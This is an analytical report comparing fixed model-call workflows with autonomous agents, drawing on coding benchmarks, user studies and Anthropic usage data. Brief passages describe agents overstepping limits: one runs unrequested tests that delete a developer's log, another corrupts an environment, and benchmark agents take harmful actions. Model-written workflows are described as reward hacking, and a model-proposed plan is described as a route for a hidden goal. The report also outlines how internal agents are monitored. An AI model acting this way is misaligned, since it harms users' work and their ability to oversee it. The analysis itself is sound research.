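Developers have since adapted Agentless in different ways. Meta wrote a simplified version, Agentless Mini, to test a model it had trained to repair software. Agentless Mini narrows the search only to files, and it gives the model a related test from the project as a guide when the model writes a new one. The system solved 41.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Nvidia's Nemotron-CORTEXA still finds the code before repairing it, but uses an agent to find the functions at fault. The agent explores a map of how the project's files and functions depend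 on one another. That system solved 68.2% of the benchmark.

AgentScope used one agent to reproduce the bug, another to fix it and a third to test the repair. It solved 63.4% of the bugs using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest score of any entry with that model. It also made several attempts at each bug and used a second model trained to pick the best one. Some of its ten-point lead over PatchPilot may come from these extra attempts rather than from its agents.

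By July 2025, the strongest systems either combined human-written stages with agents or gave one agent full control. Martinez and Franch suggest that better reasoning in newer models reduces the need for elaborate human-written structures, but their data end too early to show whether single agents now perform better. For someone who wants to keep the model non-agentic, a system like AgentScope is a poor substitute for Agentless, because people control only the order of the stages and the model can run commands and edit files in every one.

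### Faults in SWE-bench

Xia and colleagues read all 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite and found many that were unfair or too easy. In 4.3%, the issue report contained the exact patch, and in another 9.7% it described every step of the solution. In 10%, the report left out something essential. For instance, a hidden test might require an error message whose wording the report never gave, so a correct repair would fail. Another 5% suggested a misleading solution.

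The Agentless paper excluded SWE-bench Lite problems whose descriptions gave the exact patch, lacked necessary information or contained misleading advice. On the remaining 249, Agentless solved 33.7% and stayed in ninth place among the systems compared. The faulty problems therefore had little effect on its rank, though they made individual scores less meaningful.

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to solve these problems, but OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 after finding flawed tests and evidence that models had been trained on some of its tasks. Such training can raise the scores of both pipelines and agents, but it may help Agentless more because its model has to choose files largely by name. A model trained on a famous open-source project may have learned what each file does, but it has not learned this about the web shop's private code.

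The benchmark also covers a narrow kind of work. The correct repair usually changes a few lines or functions, so these problems are closer to the date repair than to a 16-hour project. Somebody had already noticed and described each fault, and the project's developers had written tests, so neither Agentless nor the agents had to decide what was worth building.

### One plan for thousands of bugs

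Agentless needed no human help while it worked on a bug because people had done all the planning beforehand, as they had for MAKER's million moves in the Towers of Hanoi.

If a pipeline takes D hours to design, each finished patch takes r hours to check, and the pipeline handles n bugs, the human time per bug is

D/n + r

Suppose designing a repair pipeline takes 500 hours. If the pipeline is used on only one bug, all 500 hours go to that bug. The design time per bug falls to 100 minutes over the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, 13 minutes over all 2,294 problems in SWE-bench, and three minutes over 10,000 bugs.

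A developer could instead make the calls herself. If splitting the work and checking the result takes her 30 minutes per bug, and checking a patch from the pipeline takes ten, the pipeline saves her 20 minutes per bug. After 1,500 bugs, it has saved as much time as it took to design. A large software company might reach that number in a year, but the web shop probably never would.

The shop could instead use somebody else's pipeline. Xia and colleagues published the code for Agentless, and other teams built on it. One added a map of the links between parts of a project, another replaced the search for faulty code, and OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate how well GPT-4o and its o1 models could program. Xia and colleagues had already done most of the planning these teams needed.

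Very little of this applies to a project that nobody has done before. The analyst's eight requests about payment reminders all helped answer one question, and her next question will probably need a different plan. She could still use a ready-made pipeline for recurring tasks, such as fixing a bug in her code, but she would have to plan the rest herself.

The coding results show that separate model calls could match an agent on a common type of short task when people had already found a good way to divide it. They leave open whether a person could find such a division for a long, unique project, and whether finding it would take less time than doing the work.

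### What organisations build and use

Companies have built products of both kinds. AppMap Navie, an assistant for code editors, follows a fixed sequence of steps without agents and solved 47.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Amazon's Q Developer lets an agent choose its path through human-written stages and solved 65.4%. Martinez and Franch classified 83 entries and found that 48 followed a human-written workflow, but only 14 of those contained no agents.

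The company nFactorial first entered a fixed pipeline, which solved 25.8% of tasks. Its next three entries let agents control the order of the work, and the best of them solved 49.2%. The company also changed its agents' roles between entries, so control over the order may explain only part of the gain.

Leaderboard entries show what companies can build, but not what their customers rely on. Anthropic has some evidence about customers from working with dozens of teams, and found that the most successful systems used simple patterns that developers could combine rather than complex frameworks. It doesn't say how many of those systems were workflows and how many were agents.

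A medical case gives a more exact comparison, although its fixed script used no language model. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated a task that a Brazilian breast specialist had been doing by hand, downloading her patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website. They wrote a script that clicked through the site in a fixed order and an agent that read each page and decided what to click. They ran both on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

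| Combined results of both rounds | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports collected, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents collected | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, though the patients and instructions were the same. Schulz and colleagues score it 100% for downloading every patient's reports, which is hard to reconcile with the five it missed.

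The test favoured the script in some ways. The website's layout didn't change during the study, so the test didn't show whether the agent could adapt to a new one. The agent also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model. But the agent had help too. Its instructions listed the main steps in order, and it used the same hand-written rules as the script to recognise the right documents. Schulz and colleagues had moved the critical steps into ordinary code because this made the agent less likely to misread its task.

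They did not measure how long either system took to build, which matters more here than the running costs. The script saves about 16 cents per report. If a developer costs $60 an hour, it would take about 380 reports to recover the cost of each extra hour spent writing or repairing the script, and the doctor's patients had only 71 reports in two years. The script may still be worth it for its speed and accuracy, but repairing it after a redesign of the laboratory's website could cancel years of savings.

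## Plans written by people and plans proposed by models

People designed both Agentless and the Brazilian doctor's script. For a one-time project, that design work can take more time than it saves, but a model can write a plan in seconds. The analyst who wants to know whether payment reminders work could describe her question to a model, ask for a list of steps, and edit the list before she sends the first request.

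There are four main ways to arrange the planning:

- A person writes the whole plan.
- A model proposes a plan, and a person edits or approves it.
- A program searches for a good workflow once, by trying many of them on example tasks, and uses the best one for every later request.
- A model writes a new workflow for each request, and a program runs it immediately.

Yang and colleagues also describe a mixed approach in which people write an outline and the model fills in the details. In many systems that answer questions from documents, the designers specify that the model will search before answering, and the model writes the search queries.

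People have plenty of time to inspect a workflow that stays the same for thousands of requests. When a model writes a new workflow for each request, usually nobody reads it before it runs.

### Hand-written workflows and free-running loops

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared workflows written by people with a model that chose its own steps. The 19 kinds of task ranged from murder mysteries to income tax, and over about six weeks each researcher built and tuned systems for one to three of them. Many of the steps in the workflows were separate calls to DeepSeek-V3.1, each given only the information needed for that step. In the autonomous version, the same model ran in a loop with the same tools and decided after each result what to do next.

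| Task | Workflow: correct | Loop: correct | Workflow: cost per 100 | Loop: cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax | 50% | 15% | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Questions about company finances | 75% | 32% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Work with medical records | 87% | 69% | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Airline baggage fees | 98% | 89% | $0.97 | $2.40 |
| Murder mysteries | 68% | 62% | $0.47 | $1.34 |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | $4.75 | $7.03 |
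| Working out a date from a description | 84% | 93% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Average of all 19 | 64% | 56% | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The hand-written workflows did better on 12 tasks and the loop on seven, though sometimes by only a point. Customer service should favour the loop because the right next step depends on what the customer says, but with only 54 test cases, the difference between 52% and 56% could be due to chance.

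The loop often failed because DeepSeek-V3.1 made mistakes calling its tools. Current models probably make fewer. The comparison also favoured the workflows in one respect, because people had tuned them, whereas the loop ran on an automatically generated prompt.

A single hand-tuned prompt averaged 56%, the same as the loop, and cost $0.46 per 100 tasks. On questions about a table of penguins, it reached 98%, compared with 63% for the workflow. Its average fell to 50% without the instructions that suggested a procedure. A person's plan can therefore help even within a single call.

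### Workflows that a program finds

Kumar and colleagues then had models design workflows for eight of the tasks. In one method, a program runs the current workflow on examples with known answers. It sends the workflow's code, some of the failures and a history of earlier changes to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrites the code. The program keeps the new version if it solves more examples. In another method, a model reads records of successful runs and then writes the whole workflow as code.

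Three of the eight tasks turned out not to need a language model: planning trips, scheduling meetings and checking whether basketball teams' deals broke league rules. The table therefore also gives averages for the other five.

| Who designed the workflow | Correct, all eight tasks | Correct, other five tasks | Cost per 100, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 64% | $0.49 |
| A model, from records of successful runs | 67% | 62% | $0.57 |
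| A model, by revising the people's workflow | 62% | 66% | $0.55 |
| A model, starting from the people's tools | 69% | 70% | $0.37 |
| A model, starting from tools that a model had designed | 76% | 67% | $0.73 |

Most of the improvement came from the three tasks that ordinary code could solve. For example, the human-written workflow planned 21% of trips correctly, while the best model-written programs planned all of them correctly without any AI calls. The gains on the other five tasks were small, and some may not be real, because the scores in the last three rows come from examples that were also used to pick the best version.

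The model did better when it designed a new workflow from the people's tools alone than when it revised the people's workflow. On trip planning, the new workflow scored 100% and the revised one 11%. The human plan may have kept the model from looking for a different approach, but the evidence is weak because each method was run only once on each task.

An earlier program called AFlow searches in a similar way. It picks one of the best workflows so far, has a model change its steps or prompts, tests the new version on examples and records the score. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), Cadet, Cheng and colleagues ran 1,701 of these searches on logic and number puzzles, at a cost of about $2.60 each. They kept all 28,568 working versions and looked for features that correlated with high scores.

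On a scale from 0 to 1, workflows whose calls added to a shared document scored 0.135 higher than those whose calls debated. Specific prompts with marked places for inserting earlier results were associated with a gain of 0.118. The prompts therefore seemed to matter about as much as how the calls were arranged. These results compare whatever workflows the search produced, so other differences between the workflows may explain part of the gains.

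A search costs $2.60, far less than weeks of a researcher's time. But every search needs a set of similar tasks with an automatic way to score the answers, so the analyst can't use one, having only a single question and not knowing its answer.

### A new workflow for each request

*OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs a separate workflow for each question. A model first defines a group of specialists, each with its own instructions, tools and memory. It then writes a program that passes the work between them. Cheng and colleagues compared the system with AFlow on 120 questions, divided equally between programming, mathematics and reading, and repeated the comparison with several models.

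With the small model GPT-5-nano, AFlow's fixed workflow beat OOPMAS by 65.4% to 51.0%, because the programs the model wrote were too unreliable. With GPT-5.2, OOPMAS scored 92.4% and led by about 27 points. A model apparently has to be fairly strong before its new plans are better than a fixed one.

However, AFlow's search found the fixed workflow, so the experiment doesn't compare a model's plans with a person's. The experiment also required one workflow to handle three different kinds of questions. In the main comparison, which used GPT-5, AFlow's workflow solved 90% of the programming questions and none of the others. A person would probably have written a workflow for each kind and a step that sorts the questions.

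OOPMAS also had feedback that an ordinary user couldn't give it. Over five rounds, the system scored each answer against the correct one, and the model diagnosed and repaired its failed workflows. Cheng and colleagues also report the result from the better of two configurations. Kumar and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write a new workflow for each request without such feedback. These workflows averaged 49%, compared with 64% for hand-written ones.

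The whole process cost about $0.30 per question with GPT-5, and more than half of that went to writing the workflows. On a harder set of questions, the cost rose to $1.50.

### What people do with a proposed plan

A person could catch a model's bad plans before they run. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. The assistant planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill, and three of its plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and the rest neither.

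Most people trusted the flawed plans, including 79% to 97% of those who couldn't edit them, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. In one task, the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both exchanges in one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, but editing raised the success rate only from zero to between 10% and 13%.

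Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. On the three flawed plans, improvements and new mistakes almost cancelled out. The three good plans, which started with perfect scores and so could only get worse, lost about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. When the task was to set an alarm, editing a correct plan reduced the success rate from about 92% to 78%.

Participants were more useful during the work itself. In the travel task the plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. A missing city in an itinerary is probably easier to notice than a step in a plan that will fail later.

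These participants were paid to work on invented tasks, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan. *Cocoa* (2024) reports a study of 16 researchers who brought questions from their own projects. An agent proposed a plan inside each researcher's project document, and the researcher could edit the steps, take some over, and correct the results. The researchers edited 28 of 86 steps and reassigned 15. They rated this system easier to steer than a chat with the same agent (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but not significantly more useful. The study measured their opinions, so it doesn't show whether editing improved the research.

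In the 90-minute sessions, most of the researchers left every step to the agent, partly because they had little time. Seven of them then used the system for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and the central idea of a project.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that browses the web and runs code after the user approves its plan. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web searches, files or code, the system solved 30.3% alone. It solved 51.9% with a simulated user, played by a language model that had a human-written plan for each question. On 18% of the questions, the system gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The gain of 22 points is therefore weak evidence of how much the human-written plans helped.

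Twelve real people also tried the system. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, information no model could have had. One participant saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Whether model-written plans bring agency back

A model that answers only separate calls can still influence a project's direction if someone uses one of those calls to request the plan. Suppose a model had proposed the analyst's plan for the payment reminders, including the request to remove impossible values. That request looks like routine cleaning, so she would probably approve it, and the study would use wrong dates. A tendency to treat odd values as errors would be enough to cause this, even if the model had no hidden goal. If a model did have a goal of its own, the plan would be an effective way to pursue it,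 because one approved line can shape dozens of later requests.

Human review probably keeps the arrangement bounded. A plan has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the analyst can read all of it before any work begins, while an agent makes many of its choices along the way. She can ask a different model to criticise the plan, change any step, or stop after the first result. The model doesn't retain its proposal between calls, so it can't push her back towards the original plan unless she includes that plan in a later request. Holden Karnofsky's example of Google Maps fits this view, since a driver who follows a suggested route still decides where to go.

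Users can also approve individual actions. *Magentic-UI*'s system needs the user's approval before it does anything irreversible, such as uploading a file, but not before it scrolls down a page. This can limit the damage when the user has missed a flaw in the plan. It wouldn't help the analyst, though, because no single step in her study is dangerous.

One argument against relying on the analyst's review is that she asks for a plan partly because she doesn't know what the study should involve. She may not notice a missing step or a better question, whereas the driver knows her destination and can tell whether she has arrived. The participants in He and colleagues' experiment had a full description of each task and still trusted most of the flawed plans.

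If the analyst writes 192 requests herself at one minute each, she spends 3.2 hours. If a model writes them and she reads each one in 20 seconds, she spends 64 minutes. This saves her about two hours, but she would have spent that time deciding what to do, so the more planning she hands over, the less she directs the project.

Kumar and colleagues' learned workflows show that a model can also get around a limit its designers took for granted. The researchers supplied tools and expected the workflows to use them. On the three tasks that ordinary code could solve, some workflows instead used programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long. Most of these programs gave good results on new examples, but they were harder to understand than a short sequence of named steps. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a form of "reward hacking" and leave auditing such workflows to later research.

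Whether a model-written plan makes the system an agent depends on who responds to the results. OOPMAS is effectively an agent, because the model writes a program, receives its score and rewrites it with no person in between. The analyst's project is different as long as she decides what to do next after each answer. If she approves plans without reading them closely and a program sends all the requests, the system works much like an agent that asks for permission once.

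The analyst can keep more control by writing the main stages before she sees the model's proposal and by listing the decisions she wants to make herself. People can check a plan's results as well as its steps if they run it in simulation first, as He and colleagues suggest. She could try the proposed plan on twenty invoices whose true dates she has looked up in the order database. If the cleaning step removes a valid invoice, she will see the mistake before it affects the study.

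## People using a chat assistant compared with people using an agent

The analyst keeps control of her study by reading each answer before she sends the next request. She could instead give an agent the invoices, the order database and her question, and read the finished analysis. Two results from 2025 seem to conflict on which would work better. In a controlled study, people solved more than twice as many programming tasks with an agent as with a chat assistant. But usage data from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, suggest that its users succeed half the time on tasks that would take a professional 19 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of those chats, had a time horizon of only about two hours when METR tested it as an agent.

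### Twenty students with Copilot and OpenHands

For the controlled study in *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions in a chat panel. Most of the students had three to five years of professional programming experience, but none had used a coding agent. In April and May 2025, each student had 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with the agent OpenHands, in random order, and did the same type of task with both.

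Some students collected data from the web and analysed it. One task was to build a table of at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and find out which of two houses had sold for more. Other students fixed bugs in large open-source packages or added features to them. One bug made a file reader reject commands in lower case.

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
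| Person's time on a correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The gain of 35 percentage points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 6 to 64 points. The standard errors are consistent with 20 attempts per tool, which would mean 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands.

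The average times are harder to compare because they cover only correct solutions. Nobody completed either data-analysis task with Copilot, so the two averages cover different mixes of tasks. They also omit the time people spent on failed attempts, which were more common with Copilot. If people spent 40 minutes on every failed attempt, they would have spent about 145 minutes per correct solution with Copilot and 39 with OpenHands.

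Chen and colleagues counted all the time a student spent with Copilot. For OpenHands, they counted only the time between the agent stopping and the student's next message restarting it. This includes reading the agent's results and writing the next request, but not watching it work or checking the final result. One student described "just kind of sitting there" while the agent ran. So the agent halves a person's labour only if she can do something else while it runs, and someone who waits for it finishes no sooner than with Copilot.

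### Where the agent saved work

The students typically pasted the study's task description into the chat, whichever tool they were using. The Copilot condition therefore shows what happens when people give a whole task to a chat assistant and then deal with problems as they arise, not how well they would have done by carefully splitting the task into smaller steps.

Much of the difference came from work students had to do outside the chat. Before they could run anything, they needed the right version of Python and the right packages. Copilot could explain an error about a missing package, but the student had to run the command to install it. One student spent about eight minutes on setup, a fifth of the available time. OpenHands usually set up the environment without being asked.

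Copilot users also ran the code themselves when debugging, while OpenHands users could tell the agent to run it and fix what went wrong. The agent could also look through the project's files, whereas some Copilot users had to interpret the instructions themselves and add more detail.

A person could recover part of this advantage without an agent. One ordinary script could install the packages, and another could run the tests and copy any errors into a draft of the next request, which she would read before sending. The model still couldn't open a file she hadn't included. The study doesn't show how much of the 35-point gap such scripts would close.

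The agent also made the work harder to follow. Fifty-five percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, although this preference fell just short of statistical significance. One student asked OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another complained that it had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. The students found the agent less mentally demanding, but tended to prefer Copilot for future work. If the analyst has to defend her study to the shop's owner, she may need to use some of the time she saved to work out what the agent did.

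### Limits of the student study

The students in the study knew Copilot well and were new to agents, so practice with agents might have widened the gap. But Copilot users could choose among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, while OpenHands always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so some of the gap could come from students who picked a weaker model.

Copilot also had an agent mode, which could choose files and propose commands for the student to approve, so students in the Copilot condition also had access to an agent. But Chen and colleagues observed that Copilot users always ran the code themselves, so few can have relied on agent mode to run it.

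The researchers chose tasks that agents had failed to solve alone, and adapted some of them. OpenHands succeeded 60% of the time with a student's help, which suggests that the students contributed a good deal. However, agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt, and the study had no condition in which OpenHands worked alone. The choice of tasks also excluded work that an agent could finish without help, which is where an agent would save the most labour.

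All the tasks came with a written description, so nobody had to decide what was worth doing. They were also much shorter than a 16-hour project, and the models used are now old. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models as agents on 690 simulated office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. GPT-4o, one of the models available to the Copilot users, completed 69% of the tasks and took a harmful action on 15%. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and took a harmful action on 2%. Newer models may have learned some of the answers from the public benchmark, and a better model would help Copilot users too. Still, a current agent would probably need less of the students' help.

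### Nineteen hours on Claude.ai

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to its models. All the data came from one week in November 2025. A Claude.ai conversation can contain many messages from a person, while an API record is a single call, with one prompt and one response. Some API records come from the middle of a longer exchange, but the data doesn't link them to the rest of it.

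The researchers had Claude read each transcript and estimate how long a professional would need for the task without AI. Claude also judged whether the task had succeeded. The researchers then grouped the transcripts by kind of task, using a US catalogue of what workers do in each occupation. They calculated the average human time and success rate for each kind and fitted a straight line:

S(t) = a − b·t

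Here *S* is the success rate, *t* is the human time in hours, and *a* and *b* are constants. The line reaches 50% at *t* = (*a* − 0.5)/*b*.

On the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, within the range of the data. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and the trend line reaches 50% only when extended beyond the data to 19 hours.

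Small errors can greatly change the estimate that success falls to 50% at 19 hours. The average Claude.ai conversation involved 3.1 hours of human work and succeeded 67% of the time. A line from there to 50% at 19 hours falls by about 1.1 percentage points per hour. The line would reach 50% at about 14 hours if success fell by 1.6 points per hour, or if Claude's grades were five points too high throughout.

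API records averaged 1.7 hours of human work and succeeded 49% of the time, even though the fitted line stays above 50% until 3.5 hours. This is probably because the line compares kinds of task, so a rare kind can count as much as a common one. The 3.5 hours therefore may not describe a typical request.

### Claude's grades and the users' choices

Appel and colleagues checked Claude's grades against a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts whose users had sent feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. They concluded that the measures were right in direction but not exact. That is enough to show that longer tasks fail more often, but it is a weak basis for a figure of 19 hours, which depends on exact success rates.

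Claude can also grade only what is in the transcript. If a user replies that the code crashes, Claude can take that into account, but if she discovers a wrong total the next morning, the transcript may still look like a success. An API record contains no later reply, and one from the middle of an agent's work may look unfinished even if the whole job succeeded. Grading errors could therefore differ between Claude.ai and the API, which could explain part of the gap between 19 and 3.5 hours.

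Selection is another problem, because Claude.ai users choose which tasks to bring, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. Suppose a model would complete 70 of 100 one-hour tasks and 30 of 100 ten-hour tasks. If users recognise 70% of the failures in advance and don't give it those tasks, the data will contain 70 successes and 9 failures among the short tasks (89% success), and 30 successes and 21 failures among the long ones (59%). The model's 50% horizon would then appear to be above ten hours when it is actually well below.

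Anthropic (2026) mentions selection in its summary of the results. It also suggests that Claude.ai users succeed on longer tasks because they break them into smaller steps and can correct the model along the way. These explanations are plausible, but the data can't show how much each contributes.

Claude estimated from the transcripts that people spent an average of 15 minutes on a task that would have taken 3.1 hours without AI, or about one minute for every twelve of unaided work. Counting the failures, they spent about 23 minutes per success. If this is roughly right, Claude.ai users get much more work out of each message than they would by splitting their work into five-minute units that each need two minutes of attention. But transcripts are a poor record of time spent running code or checking figures elsewhere. Anthropic had used the same kind of estimate in an earlier analysis of 100,000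 conversations.

The main text of Anthropic's later editions gives no new value for either horizon. In the March 2026 edition, using February data, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API because of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code splits a job into many API calls, and Anthropic's analysis labels each as a separate task. A new API figure would therefore depend partly on how agents divide their work and be hard to compare with the earlier figure of 3.5 hours.

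### Why both results can be true

The two results come from different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared people using a chat assistant with people using an agent. Appel and colleagues compared single calls with conversations guided by people, and some of those single calls may have been steps in an agent's work. It is quite possible that a person with an agent does better than a person with a chat assistant, who does better than a single call.

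The contrast between 19 hours on Claude.ai and two hours in METR's tests is also misleading. METR's agents had no human help and couldn't choose their tasks. If people could correct the agents halfway through and withdraw tasks that looked hopeless, the agents' horizon would rise.

Time limits may explain more of the apparent conflict. Eight minutes of setup mattered in a 40-minute session but would be less than 1% of a 19-hour project. Claude.ai users could also stop and come back the next day. But running code and copying errors into the chat takes more time as a project grows, so longer projects would remove only part of the agent's advantage.

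Conversation alone is unlikely to explain the high success rate on Claude.ai. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, models did much worse when an instruction arrived over several messages. But their simulated user only revealed requirements, while a real user can also point out wrong answers. If conversation does help on long tasks, the benefit probably comes from such corrections, and it must outweigh the confusion that a long exchange can cause.

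### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with developers listing tasks from their own work and marking the ones they would give to a model. Researchers would then randomly assign all the tasks to conditions, including those the developers would have kept for themselves. Every condition would use the same model and the same scripts for installing packages and running code. Hidden tests or independent reviewers would judge the results.

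The main comparison needs four conditions, which vary whether the developer sends the whole task in one request or splits it into small ones, and whether she can react to the answers. If she can't react, she writes everything in advance. Otherwise, she can report errors, ask for corrections and, if she has split the task, change the remaining requests. The success rates in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

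| | No reaction to results | Reaction to results |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one request | 40% | 60% |
| Task split into small requests | 45% | 75% |

With these numbers, splitting the task adds five points when the developer can't react and 15 when she can. Being able to react adds 20 points if the task is left whole and 30 if it is split. Most of the benefit would therefore come from feedback, and splitting would mainly make that feedback more useful.

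The developers' marks would show how much selection affects the success rate. If split tasks with feedback succeeded 75% of the time overall but 85% of the time among the tasks developers would have chosen, selection would add ten percentage points to the success rate in that condition. Usage data from the same developers would show only the 85%.

Two more conditions would use an agent, one working alone and one with a developer who could spend as many minutes on it as on the split requests. The researchers would have to count time spent on failed tasks as well as successful ones. They would also need far more than 20 people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 tasks in each condition, or roughly 1,000 across all six. Even if each task took only one hour, the experiment would need about half a working year of developer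 time.

### The move from chat to agents

According to Appel and colleagues, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a task with little discussion rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. New features, such as memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with the model more closely.

Experienced users also delegated less. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group worked through more tasks step by step and succeeded about five percentage points more often. The difference in success rate was still four points after Anthropic accounted for task type, model, purpose and country. Practice may have made these users better at directing the model, although people with poor results may also have left before the comparison.

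For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with its chat service and Cowork, which can also work autonomously. People writing a blog post or article typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with the model in chat or Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session contained one human prompt. The requests were similar, so the difference came mostly from how people worked with the product. Claude Code sessions still gave the model more freedom when the comparison was limited to Sonnet, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference. These figures show that people can skip the intermediate rounds, but Anthropic didn't compare the quality of the posts, so we can't tell what people lose by doing so.

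*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread. Individual employees' output also rose when they adopted new AI tools, so the increase can't be explained by adopters having been better workers all along. But they may have adopted the tools when they had suitable work, and more code isn't necessarily better code. The study also compares employees with their own earlier way of working, which wasn't always a chat assistant.

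By August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, instant replies would make those sessions up to five times as fast. The same source reports that work to set up and supervise AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

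Anthropic has responded by letting the model lead more of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company estimates from internal records that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were running at a time on the company's main internal platform, and an automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people.

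## Developers who split an issue and developers who hand it over whole

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft work on 33 open issues (bug reports or feature requests) in software they knew well. Developers who handed whole issues to an agent succeeded less than half as often as those who split them. This is a drawback of giving agents larger jobs, which is one remedy if they spend most of a session waiting for a person.

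### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

Each developer worked on an open-source project they had already contributed to. They used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers asked the developers to use the agent for everything except small manual changes.

The developers were satisfied with the final code for 16 of the 33 issues. They dropped four others for external reasons, such as doubts that the reported problem was real. Excluding those four, the success rate was 55%.

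Some developers gave the agent the complete issue description and asked it to solve the issue, which Kumar and colleagues call the one-shot strategy. Others used an incremental strategy, dividing the issue into subtasks and requesting each one when they were satisfied with the result of the last.

| | Incremental | One-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 83% | 38% |
| Average prompts per issue | 11.0 | 7.0 |
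| Issues on which the developer read existing code | 83% | 60% |
| Requests for code that included expert knowledge | 64% | 47% |

Expert knowledge here means anything about the code or its conventions that the agent couldn't have learned from the issue or from error messages.

The incremental strategy took more prompts per issue than the one-shot strategy but fewer per solved issue. Dividing the prompts by the success rates gives about 13 for each solved issue with the incremental strategy and 18 with the one-shot strategy. Prompt counts are a crude measure of labour, though, and they leave out the extra reading. The researchers did not analyse how long each activity took, because the developers were thinking aloud as they worked.

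### Why the gap may not come from splitting

The developers chose their own strategies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One developer handed the agent self-contained issues whole but guided it through those that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the split issues were harder, and the true benefit of splitting could be larger than 45 points.

Other differences favoured the incremental group. To divide an issue, a developer has to know roughly where the changes belong, and someone who knows that is more likely to solve the issue by any method. Developers who supplied expert knowledge solved 14 of 22 issues, compared with two of seven for those who supplied none. Those who wrote some of the code by hand solved 11 of 14, compared with five of 15 for those who didn't. Results also varied by type of issue, as developers solved all five bugs that affected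 only the user interface but only five of the 13 other bugs.

The number of issues behind the two success rates is also unclear. Ten successes out of 12 and six out of 16 would match both percentages and account for all 16 successes. With those counts, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 14 to 78 percentage points. But Kumar and colleagues also report 18 incremental issues when they describe how often people read code, and removing four issues would leave 14, not 12. The categories may have overlapped, since developers often continued in small steps after a one-shot attempt fell short. The researchers warn against generalising from so few issues.

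The developers also judged their own success, and nobody ran hidden tests to check their judgments. They counted an issue as solved if they would submit the code to the project, perhaps after final configuration or testing. A developer who had inspected every step might have been more confident in the result or noticed more faults.

Finally, both groups used an agent that could search the project, open and edit files, and run tests after each prompt. With separate calls to a non-agentic model, the developer would have had to do those things herself, as users of chat assistants do, so 11 prompts probably underestimates the number of calls she would need. But she would have avoided some damage. In one session, the agent ran tests that nobody had requested and deleted the log the developer was reading. In another, its commands corrupted the environment so badly that the developer gave up on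 the issue.

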